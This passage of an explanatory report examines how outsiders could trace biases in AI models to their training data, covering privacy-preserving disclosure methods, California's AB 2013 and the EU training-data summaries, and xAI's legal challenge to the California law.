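- The company does not pass the data to other parties or let them see the data.
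- The company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends.
- Its records explain why it needed these data and why other data would not do.

The processing must also be "strictly necessary". The European Commission had proposed "necessary", according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), but the Parliament and the Council insisted on the stricter wording. The EU's data protection authorities had also insisted on it, in an opinion summarised by the National Law Review.

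For systems that are not high-risk, the bias must also be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. The new law gives the example of software that assesses applications for public permits or licences. It is less clear that an image generator's tendency to depict engineers as men would qualify. The article also does not require the companies it newly covers to look for bias.

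These rules make outside checks difficult. A developer who labels people's race under Article 4a cannot give the labels to an independent researcher and must eventually delete them, but could still publish totals that identify nobody. The article covers only providers and users of AI systems, so a university team that just studies a dataset would need another legal basis, such as the GDPR's provisions for research.

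### Publishing only totals

Developers can allow some tracing without publishing the corpus. The table lists six arrangements and what outsiders can do under each.

| Arrangement | Who can read the documents | What outsiders can do |
|---|---|---|
| Published totals | The developer | Compare the totals with a model's output |
| Search without downloads | The developer; users may see extracts | Count phrases and look for exact matches |
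| Totals with added noise | The developer | Compare output with totals for common words and large groups |
| Secure room | A few approved visitors | Use any method the room's rules and computer allow |
| Regulator's inspection | Officials | Read whatever the officials publish |
| Cryptographic or hardware proof | The developer | Verify the result of an agreed calculation |

Aggregate counts are the simplest data to publish. A developer could report how many pictures of engineers show women, or how often "engineer" occurs near "he" and "she". Outsiders could then calculate pointwise mutual information (PMI) and compare the corpus with the model's output. They could not search the corpus for a sentence, estimate a document's influence or retrain the model without that document.

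They would also depend on how the developer counted. If a developer counted all its pictures of engineers, including those whose captions state a gender, its model could appear to exaggerate the gender imbalance in the data when it does not, as the results of Seshadri and colleagues show. Outsiders might suspect that the captions explained the difference, but they could not check.

### Search without downloads

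A search tool can show users how often a phrase they choose occurs in the training data without letting them download the data. The count would be enough to test whether an unusual sentence from a model occurs there, but users would need to read an extract to understand the context.

Liu and colleagues warn that OLMoTrace could make personal, copyrighted and toxic text in the training data easier to find. The web pages in a corpus were usually public already, but a private detail on an obscure page is hard to find until billions of pages are collected and made searchable. LAION's makers offered a search tool so that people could find pictures of themselves and ask for their removal, but Hong and colleagues point out that others could use it to gather information about those people. Removal was not simple either. When someone found their own medical records in LAION-5B, one of its makers replied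 that the website hosting the pictures was responsible.

Repeated searches can reconstruct the text of documents even if a tool hides them and shows only counts. Suppose a page contains "Jane Doe's number is" followed by ten digits. If the tool reports whether any phrase occurs, a user can find the number one digit at a time. Each digit takes at most ten searches, so the full number takes at most 100, compared with up to ten billion for guessing all ten digits at once.

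The same method works for ordinary sentences. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, finding the next 20 tokens takes at most a million searches. A single Infini-gram lookup takes 20 milliseconds, so a million would take about five and a half hours. Trying likely tokens first would be much faster.

A tool could refuse to report phrases that occur fewer than, say, ten times. This would protect Jane Doe's number unless it appeared on many pages, but it would also hide most of the rare phrases that are the best evidence of a source. Limiting the number of searches would slow an attacker without hiding rare phrases, but it would also slow a researcher who wanted to check thousands of outputs.

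### Totals with added noise

Totals can reveal facts about individuals too. Suppose a developer reports that 40 résumés in its corpus mention a disability. One person has their résumé removed, and the updated total is 39. If nothing else in the corpus has changed, anyone who knows about the removal can infer that the person's résumé mentioned a disability.

Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise to each published number. Let D and D′ be two versions of a corpus that differ in one record, and let M be the procedure that produces the published number. The procedure satisfies differential privacy with parameter ε if, for every set S of possible results,

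$$P(M(D)\in S) \le e^{\varepsilon}\,P(M(D')\in S).$$

The smaller ε is, the less a result can depend on any one record. For a count, the usual method adds noise x drawn from a distribution with density proportional to e^(−ε|x|), which has a standard deviation of √2/ε.

With ε = 0.5, the standard deviation is about 2.8. The developer might publish 43 before the removal and 38 after it, or 37 and then 41. Any published number is at most e^0.5, or 1.65, times as likely if the résumé mentions a disability as if it does not. Someone who initially put the chance of a mention at 50% could therefore raise their estimate to at most 62%.

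The protection weakens with every answer. A user who asked for the same count 100 times and averaged the results would reduce the noise to a standard deviation of 0.28, and could usually work out the exact number. The developer therefore has to limit the sum of the ε values across all answers. If 100 answers equally share a limit of 0.5, each gets 0.005, and the standard deviation rises to 283. Noise that large hardly matters for a count in the millions, but it makes a count of 40 useless.

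A developer can reduce the noise by limiting how many counts each picture affects. For example, a table might list the numbers of men and women in pictures for each of several thousand words, like the one behind the comparison of LAION with Stable Diffusion. If the developer counts each picture for at most five words, adding or removing one picture changes at most five counts, by one each. With ε = 1 for the whole table, each count then needs noise with a standard deviation of about 7. The share of women would typically be off by 5 to 7 percentage points for a word with 100 pictures, but by less than 0.1 percentage points for a word with 10,000. Researchers could therefore still compare the training data with the output for common words.

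The noise in this example protects single pictures, not people who appear in many of them. Someone who appears in a thousand pictures could change the counts a thousand times as much, so hiding that person would require a thousand times the noise, unless the developer used only a few pictures of each person.

Differential privacy works well for studying bias that comes from millions of examples, because no single example changes the totals much. It cannot help trace a harmful sentence to one document, because it is designed to hide whether any one document is in the corpus.

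### Secure rooms

In September 2024, lawyers for Sarah Silverman, Ta-Nehisi Coates and other authors agreed with OpenAI on rules for inspecting its training data. Futurism reported that this was the first time the company had let outsiders see the data. A federal magistrate judge adopted the rules, according to Law360's *Order Lays Out Security Details For ChatGPT Discovery* (2024).

The inspection takes place at OpenAI's San Francisco office, on a computer without internet or other network access. TechStory reports that visitors must sign non-disclosure agreements and may not bring phones, computers or cameras. It adds that they can take notes on a computer in the room but may not copy training data into them, and that OpenAI staff supervise the transfer of the notes at the end of each day.

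Courts have used similar arrangements in other cases. Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025) reports that a court ordered another AI developer to produce its training data and told the parties to file a security plan under seal. In the *New York Times* suit against OpenAI, the court allowed inspection of ChatGPT's source code only in a secure room without internet access.

A room like this could in principle support nearly every tracing method, because visitors have the documents. In practice, the computer limits what they can do. Searching for a book's title is easy once someone has indexed the text. A machine with one graphics processor would classify only about 700,000 documents in a week at the speed of the political classifier that Ceron and colleagues used. Influence functions would also require the model and many more processors, and a removal experiment would require a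 new training run.

The authors' lawyers were looking for evidence about their clients' books, not for the causes of stereotypes. A researcher who wanted to study bias this way would need the developer's consent or a court order. Even then, non-disclosure rules could stop them from publishing the examples that would convince other people.

### Inspection by regulators

A regulator can demand access that a researcher would have to negotiate. The 2026 amendments give the European AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, detailed powers over systems built on such models when the same company or group develops both. Cuatrecasas lists requests for information, on-site inspections, binding commitments and fines. If an inspection covered the training data, officials could check the developer's figures against a sample or require the developer to run a particular count.

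This would reduce dependence on the developer's goodwill, but officials would still need the staff and computers to use such access. They would also choose what to investigate, and a regulator checking whether a company obeys the law may have no reason to ask why its model draws engineers as men. Outsiders would see only the conclusions that the regulator published, which might omit the supporting data to protect business secrets.

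### Proofs about hidden data

A developer can use cryptographic hashes to show that it has not changed its corpus since an earlier date. It hashes every document, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash remains. It then publishes that final hash, which reveals nothing useful about the documents but would change if anyone altered a single word.

To prove later that a document belongs to the corpus, the developer reveals the document and the other hashes needed to recalculate the final hash from it. For a corpus of 3.2 billion documents, the size of OLMo 2's training data, the proof needs about 32 hashes of 32 bytes each, or about a kilobyte in total.

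A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer show that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing the data. For instance, the developer could prove that 25% of the captions containing "engineer" in the committed corpus also carry the label "woman". Such proofs usually take far more computation than the calculation they verify, so proving simple counts is more realistic than proving gradients for billions of documents.

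Special hardware is a less demanding alternative. Some processors can run a program in a protected area that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The processor signs the result together with a hash of the program. An outside researcher could write the program, the developer could supply the corpus, and both could see the result. This could support almost any tracing method, as long as the output did not reveal too much. The researcher would have to trust the processor's maker and assume that nobody had found a way into the protected area.

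LAION's clean-up shows how a simple version can work. The child-protection organisations gave LAION hashes instead of images, so it could find matches without opening the links. A company with a secret corpus could make the same comparison and use a zero-knowledge proof or protected hardware to show that it had done so.

These techniques verify a calculation on the data the developer supplied, but they do not show that a model was trained on those data and no others. A developer could leave the pirated books out of the committed corpus and still train on them. Ruling this out would require a proof that covers the training run itself, which would take much more computation. A valid proof also would not correct a bad classifier's mistakes.

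### Repeating a study

When data are public, other researchers can repeat a study using different methods. They can run another classifier on the documents that Ceron and colleagues labelled, or select LAION captions differently. Under most of the restricted arrangements, a second team would need the developer's permission and might receive a different version of the corpus. If the developer disliked the first team's results, it could refuse the second team access. A fixed copy held by an independent archive and identified by a published hash would at least ensure that both teams used the same data.

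Public datasets that consist of links have a milder form of this problem. When Hong and colleagues downloaded their part of CommonPool in April 2025, 21.4% of the image links no longer worked, two years after the makers had downloaded every image. In 19% of those failures, the website refused access. Broken links may sometimes protect people who no longer want their pictures in the dataset, though the captions remain. They also mean that anyone who repeats the audit will examine a slightly different collection from the one used to train earlier models.

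## What disclosure laws require and what the disclosures allow

California and the European Union require developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, but the data themselves can stay secret. A summary therefore exposes far less than a public corpus, but it may also be of little use for finding the source of a bias.

### California's AB 2013

The California law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main provisions, reproduced in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 3111*, apply to generative AI systems and services released since 1 January 2022 and available to Californians, whether free or paid. Developers must post documentation about the training data on their websites before they offer such a system or a substantially modified version. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, notes that retraining and fine-tuning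 can count as substantial modifications. The law has no exemption for small companies or for models that anyone can download.

The documentation must include a "high-level summary" of the datasets that covers at least twelve topics:

- the sources or owners of the datasets
- how the datasets serve the system's purpose
- the number of data points, which may be a range or an estimate
- the types of data points, or the types of labels if the data have labels
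- whether the data include material under copyright, trademark or patent
- whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets
- whether they contain personal information
- whether they contain aggregate consumer information
- whether the developer cleaned or modified the data, and for what purpose
- when the developer collected the data, and whether collection continues
- when the developer first used the datasets
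- whether the developer used synthetic data, meaning data that software generated

None of these topics concerns the people or opinions in the data. A developer whose pictures carry gender labels might have to disclose that the labels exist, but not how many of them are "woman".

Systems are exempt if they are used only for security and integrity, are used only to operate aircraft in national airspace, or are military or national security systems available only to federal bodies.

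An earlier version of the bill required a description of each dataset. According to the law firm ECJ, legislators replaced this with the high-level summary because a developer's choice of datasets might be a trade secret. The firm doubts that one collective summary is enough, since a list of sources would not show which source supplied which dataset.

AB2013 sets no penalty of its own. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, expects the state's attorney general to enforce it through California's Unfair Competition Law. As of January 2026, the attorney general had not issued guidance or begun enforcement. Popular AI reports that the state's Justice Department has asked for money for this work.

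### The European summary

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content, using a template from the European Commission. According to the Act's preamble, the summary should be comprehensive in scope but not technically detailed, so that copyright holders and others can exercise their rights while developers keep their trade secrets.

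The template is more specific than the California list. It has separate fields for public datasets, licensed datasets, other private datasets, crawled websites, user data and synthetic data. Developers report the size of each type of content in one of three broad brackets. They must name private datasets from third parties only if their use is already public knowledge. For crawled websites, the Commission asks large companies to list only the top 10% of domain names, ranked by the amount of content taken from them.

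The Commission began enforcing these rules on 2 August 2026. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For models that were on the EU market before August 2025, providers have until August 2027 to comply.

### What developers have published

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* has fewer than 300 words and covers all the company's systems together. It lists public data, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. The datasets contain "trillions of tokens" of text, images, audio and video, some of which may be copyrighted or include personal information. OpenAI began collecting data in about 2018 and first used its datasets to develop systems in 2021. The 2021 date presumably refers only to systems the law covers, because OpenAI had released language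 models before then.

Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026) compares this with the summary from Anthropic, which covers the topics one by one with more explanation. Neither company names a specific dataset. Goodwin expects many smaller developers to model their summaries on these two.

A filled-in European template is longer but not much more informative. xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) puts the training data in the highest size bracket for every type of content: more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video. The template asks for a list of large public datasets, but xAI wrote only that its main source was publicly available content from the internet. Under domain names, it listed kinds of site, such as patent databases and community sites.

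The company, by then renamed SpacexAI, published a second version five weeks later, when it released Grok 4.6. SpacexAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) lists X, the company's social network, as a source of posts, images and videos. It also discloses that the additional training for Grok 4.6 used anonymised records of work in Cursor, a programming tool. Apart from X, it still names no website that supplied data.

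Researchers at Stanford University rate developers' openness in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, reports that in the December 2025 edition they found the composition of training data to be among the most opaque aspects of AI systems, especially how developers acquired the data and what the data were like. That edition appeared before AB 2013 took effect, so it describes the situation the law was meant to change. The summaries from OpenAI and xAI suggest that little has changed since.

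### Could a reader trace a bias with these summaries?

The table compares the main fields with the information that tracing would require.

| Field | What OpenAI and xAI report | What tracing would require |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Broad groups of data; kinds of website | Names of datasets and websites, with the amount from each |
| Size | Trillions of tokens; more than a billion images | Number of documents or pictures on a given subject |
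| Type of content | Text, images, audio and video, with a few examples | Captions, labels and the documents themselves |
| Languages (EU only) | "Strong English coverage" and many other languages | Share of each language |
| Personal or copyrighted material | OpenAI: may be present | Which people and which works |
| Cleaning | OpenAI: various techniques; xAI: keyword rules and classifiers | The rules and classifiers, with samples of what they removed |
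| Dates | OpenAI: since about 2018; xAI: crawling from January 2024 to June 2026 | Date of each document |
| Synthetic data | Used by both; xAI names Grok models as a source | The generated examples |

A reader could not use xAI's summary to count women and men by occupation. The comparison of LAION with Stable Diffusion relied on captions to find engineers and labels to tell women from men. A total of more than a billion images does not show what share of the engineers in them are women. A summary that named a public dataset would help much more, because a reader could look up counts that researchers have already made for it. xAI's examples are also hard to use. The first version of the summary mentions photographs among the images and the second does not, so a reader cannot tell whether the data changed or only the wording.

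Disclosures are slightly more useful for tracing political slant. Ceron and colleagues classified samples of documents, which requires more than a summary, but they also counted documents from 94 news outlets with a known leaning. A list of domain names would allow a rough version of that count if it gave the amount of text from each site. Without the amounts, even the direction of the estimated slant could be wrong. Suppose a corpus includes 80 left-leaning outlets with 1,000 pages each and 20 right-leaning outlets with 10,000 pages each. Four-fifths of the listed outlets would be left-leaning, but the corpus would have 80,000 left-leaning pages and 200,000 right-leaning ones. xAI does not currently provide a list of domain names.

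Researchers cannot search the training data without access to its text. An end date for the data might rule out some documents, since a page written in August 2026 cannot have influenced a model whose data ended in June. But xAI says it continues to refine the model on newer data, and OpenAI gives no end date.

A reader also could not estimate the influence of training examples, which requires both the examples and the model's parameters. Nor could they run a removal experiment on the developer's own corpus.

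The summaries do occasionally provide a lead. Someone who knows that Grok was trained on posts from X could collect public posts about engineers, count the pronouns, and train one small model with those posts and another without them. This would show whether such posts can produce a bias, but not whether they produced Grok's, because the summary does not give the share of the training data that came from X or describe which posts the filters removed.

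### xAI's challenge to the California law

To get more useful summaries, a state would have to demand more detail, but xAI argues that California already demands more than the Constitution allows. The company sued the attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025 and published a short disclosure the next day as a precaution. It then asked for a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped California from enforcing the law against it during the case. *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) sets out the company's three claims.

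xAI first argues that the disclosure law takes its property. The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use without compensation, and the Supreme Court held in 1984 that trade secrets can be property. A trade secret is valuable only while others lack it, so publishing it destroys the property. In xAI's example, many developers train on the websites of American courts, but one that also finds a less obvious source of legal text may build a better legal model. A rival who learned the name of that source could immediately start collecting the same text. xAI makes similar arguments about the size of its datasets and its methods of cleaning them. It protects this information with confidentiality agreements and restricted access, as trade secret law requires.

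The timing strengthens this claim. xAI began investing in its data in 2023, before legislators introduced the bill, yet the law applies to systems released as early as 2022. Sokhansanj agrees that this could help xAI, because the outcome depends partly on whether a company could reasonably expect its secrets to stay secret.

xAI's second claim rests on the First Amendment, which protects a speaker's choice to stay silent, even about facts. Courts usually apply strict scrutiny to laws that compel particular statements, which means that the state must show a compelling interest and a rule closely fitted to it. xAI has a recent precedent from the court that is now hearing its appeal. In 2024, that court applied strict scrutiny to a California law requiring social media companies to report on their content moderation.

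xAI also accuses California of targeting viewpoints. According to its motion, the state Senate's analysis of the bill gave helping to "identify and mitigate biases" as a purpose of the disclosures. xAI argues that the state is trying to influence what models say by exposing what they learn from. Developers might drop datasets that officials could consider biased. Consumers, the company adds, learn more from tests of a finished model, such as the political bias tests it publishes, than from a list of ingredients that only competitors can interpret.

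Finding the source of a model's bias requires information about its training data, because no test of output can show where the bias came from. Anyone can measure the bias in a model's output without that information, and a vague summary of the data does not improve the measurement.

Finally, xAI argues that the law is too vague to follow because it does not define "dataset" or make clear whether a high-level summary means "100 words or 100 pages". PPC Land's *xAI sues California over law forcing AI firms to reveal training secrets* describes an example from the complaint, in which a developer might satisfy the law by naming "the Internet" as a source or might have to name the Library of Congress. OpenAI's summary shows that one large developer thinks a brief summary is enough, but California has not confirmed this.

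### The denial and the appeal

Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction on 4 March 2026. He accepted that xAI had the right to sue, since it had published only a partial disclosure and California had not ruled out enforcement. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports that he considered datasets capable of being trade secrets in principle, but found that xAI had mostly described the industry in general. xAI had not alleged that its own datasets were unique or unusually large, or that its cleaning methods were distinctive, and it had acknowledged that many developers' datasets overlap.

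The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces much of the ruling on speech. Bernal considered the summaries commercial speech because they inform people choosing between products. Someone might want to know, for example, whether a model was trained on medical data. He therefore applied a less demanding test, under which the law must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary. He found a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win on this claim, but to get an injunction xAI had to show that it was likely to win.

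Bernal also rejected the idea that California wanted to influence models' output. One phrase xAI had quoted about data "riddled" with biases came from a trade union federation that supported the bill, and the law itself does not regulate what a model may learn or output. On vagueness, he thought the list of topics made the meaning of a high-level summary clear enough at this stage, and noted that xAI used the word "dataset" with ease in its own complaint.

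xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. According to Popular AI, its reply brief argues that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals which data to collect. California answers that xAI has still not identified a specific secret it would have to publish. In its brief, quoted in MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026), the state calls the required information "classic commercial speech". It also argues that the summaries help people work out where a system's biases might come from, which the summaries published so far hardly do.

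Several organisations filed briefs in support of California. Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes one brief, which argues that courts should review laws like this one leniently because accurate product information helps people make decisions as consumers and citizens. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that if the court applies strict scrutiny and strikes the law down, nearly any disclosure law could be at risk.

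The court heard the case on 18 November 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The question is hard for the state to answer because the law requires summaries to include the twelve topics but does not limit them to those. The court had not published a decision by 28 November. Bernal has paused the rest of the case until it does, but developers must still publish their summaries.

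Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements* reports that, in a separate case that month, the same court let California require companies to publish emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, but for now blocked it from requiring reports on indirect emissions or climate-related financial risk. The ruling on AB 2013 could likewise allow some required disclosures and block others.

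xAI's trade secret claim is weaker because of what it and its competitors have already published. xAI's European summary gives size brackets and collection dates for Grok 4.5, so those facts are evidently not secret at that level of detail. Sokhansanj similarly argues that if California accepts the summaries from OpenAI and Anthropic, xAI would need to explain why an equally general one would harm it more. The claim would be much stronger against a demand for the names of websites and the amount of text from each, which a rough check for political slant would need.

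Free speech objections raise a similar difficulty. AB 2013 is easier to defend because it requires developers to disclose general facts and does not require them to report on bias. A law that required them to count the female engineers or left-leaning documents in their training data would be far more useful for tracing. But it would also make developers publish classifications that people dispute, and xAI could argue more plausibly that the state was taking sides. Legislators could reduce the trade secret problem by letting developers black out sensitive details, as another California law, SB 53, does, or by having developers give those details only to a regulator or to approved researchers.

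### Contents and reasons

Orr, writing in October 2026, argues that even a detailed list of a dataset's contents would not be enough, because it would not explain why the developer included them, and people need those reasons to contest the choice. Developers improvise many decisions when they build datasets, then describe the process as if it had been orderly, which leaves out the choices they made and the fact that they could have chosen differently.

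His example is web crawlers, the programs that collect pages for training. Outsiders do not know how the crawlers of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI find pages or prioritise them. Earlier research found that crawlers can favour older, well-linked, English-language pages from institutions. If these pages mention few female engineers, the corpus will too, even though nobody decided to leave women out.

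This is a good argument for asking about reasons, but not for ranking them above contents. Researchers who have the contents can measure a skew and test its effects without knowing anyone's motives, as they did with LAION and Dolma. If they had only the reasons, they would have to take the developer's word for the result. The reasons are most useful later, when someone wants to correct the skew and needs to know which rule to change.

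The laws do require developers to give some reasons. Under AB 2013, they must explain the purpose of cleaning the data and how the datasets serve the system. OpenAI says that cleaning improves "performance and accuracy", which would fit almost any choice. SpacexAI's second summary is a little more helpful because it describes rules specific enough for a reader to object to. The company says it uses a US government list of piracy markets to help decide which websites to exclude, and that it generates synthetic data for languages and subjects where real examples are scarce.

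Some arguments that defenders of the summaries made before Orr's article appeared are relevant to it. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), from a policy group that supports the law, describes transparency as "often the first step toward accountability" and calls for independent evaluation to follow. On this view, a summary has to give researchers and regulators enough information to ask a developer better questions, but it doesn't have to explain a bias. The mention of Cursor data in xAI's second summary does this, since few outsiders would otherwise have known to ask about it. OpenAI's four broad groups of data would fit almost any large developer, so they don't help anyone form a specific question.

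Tech Policy Press' *What data was your AI trained on?* compares AB 2013 with nutrition labels and drug disclosures, which manufacturers also resisted as excessive. The comparison supports disclosure in principle more than it supports the current summaries. A nutrition label lists the sugar in a particular product, so shoppers can compare brands. OpenAI's summary covers all its products and states that the data "may include" personal information. Someone choosing between two chatbots could not tell from it which was trained on more medical research, let alone which was trained on fewer stereotypes about engineers.
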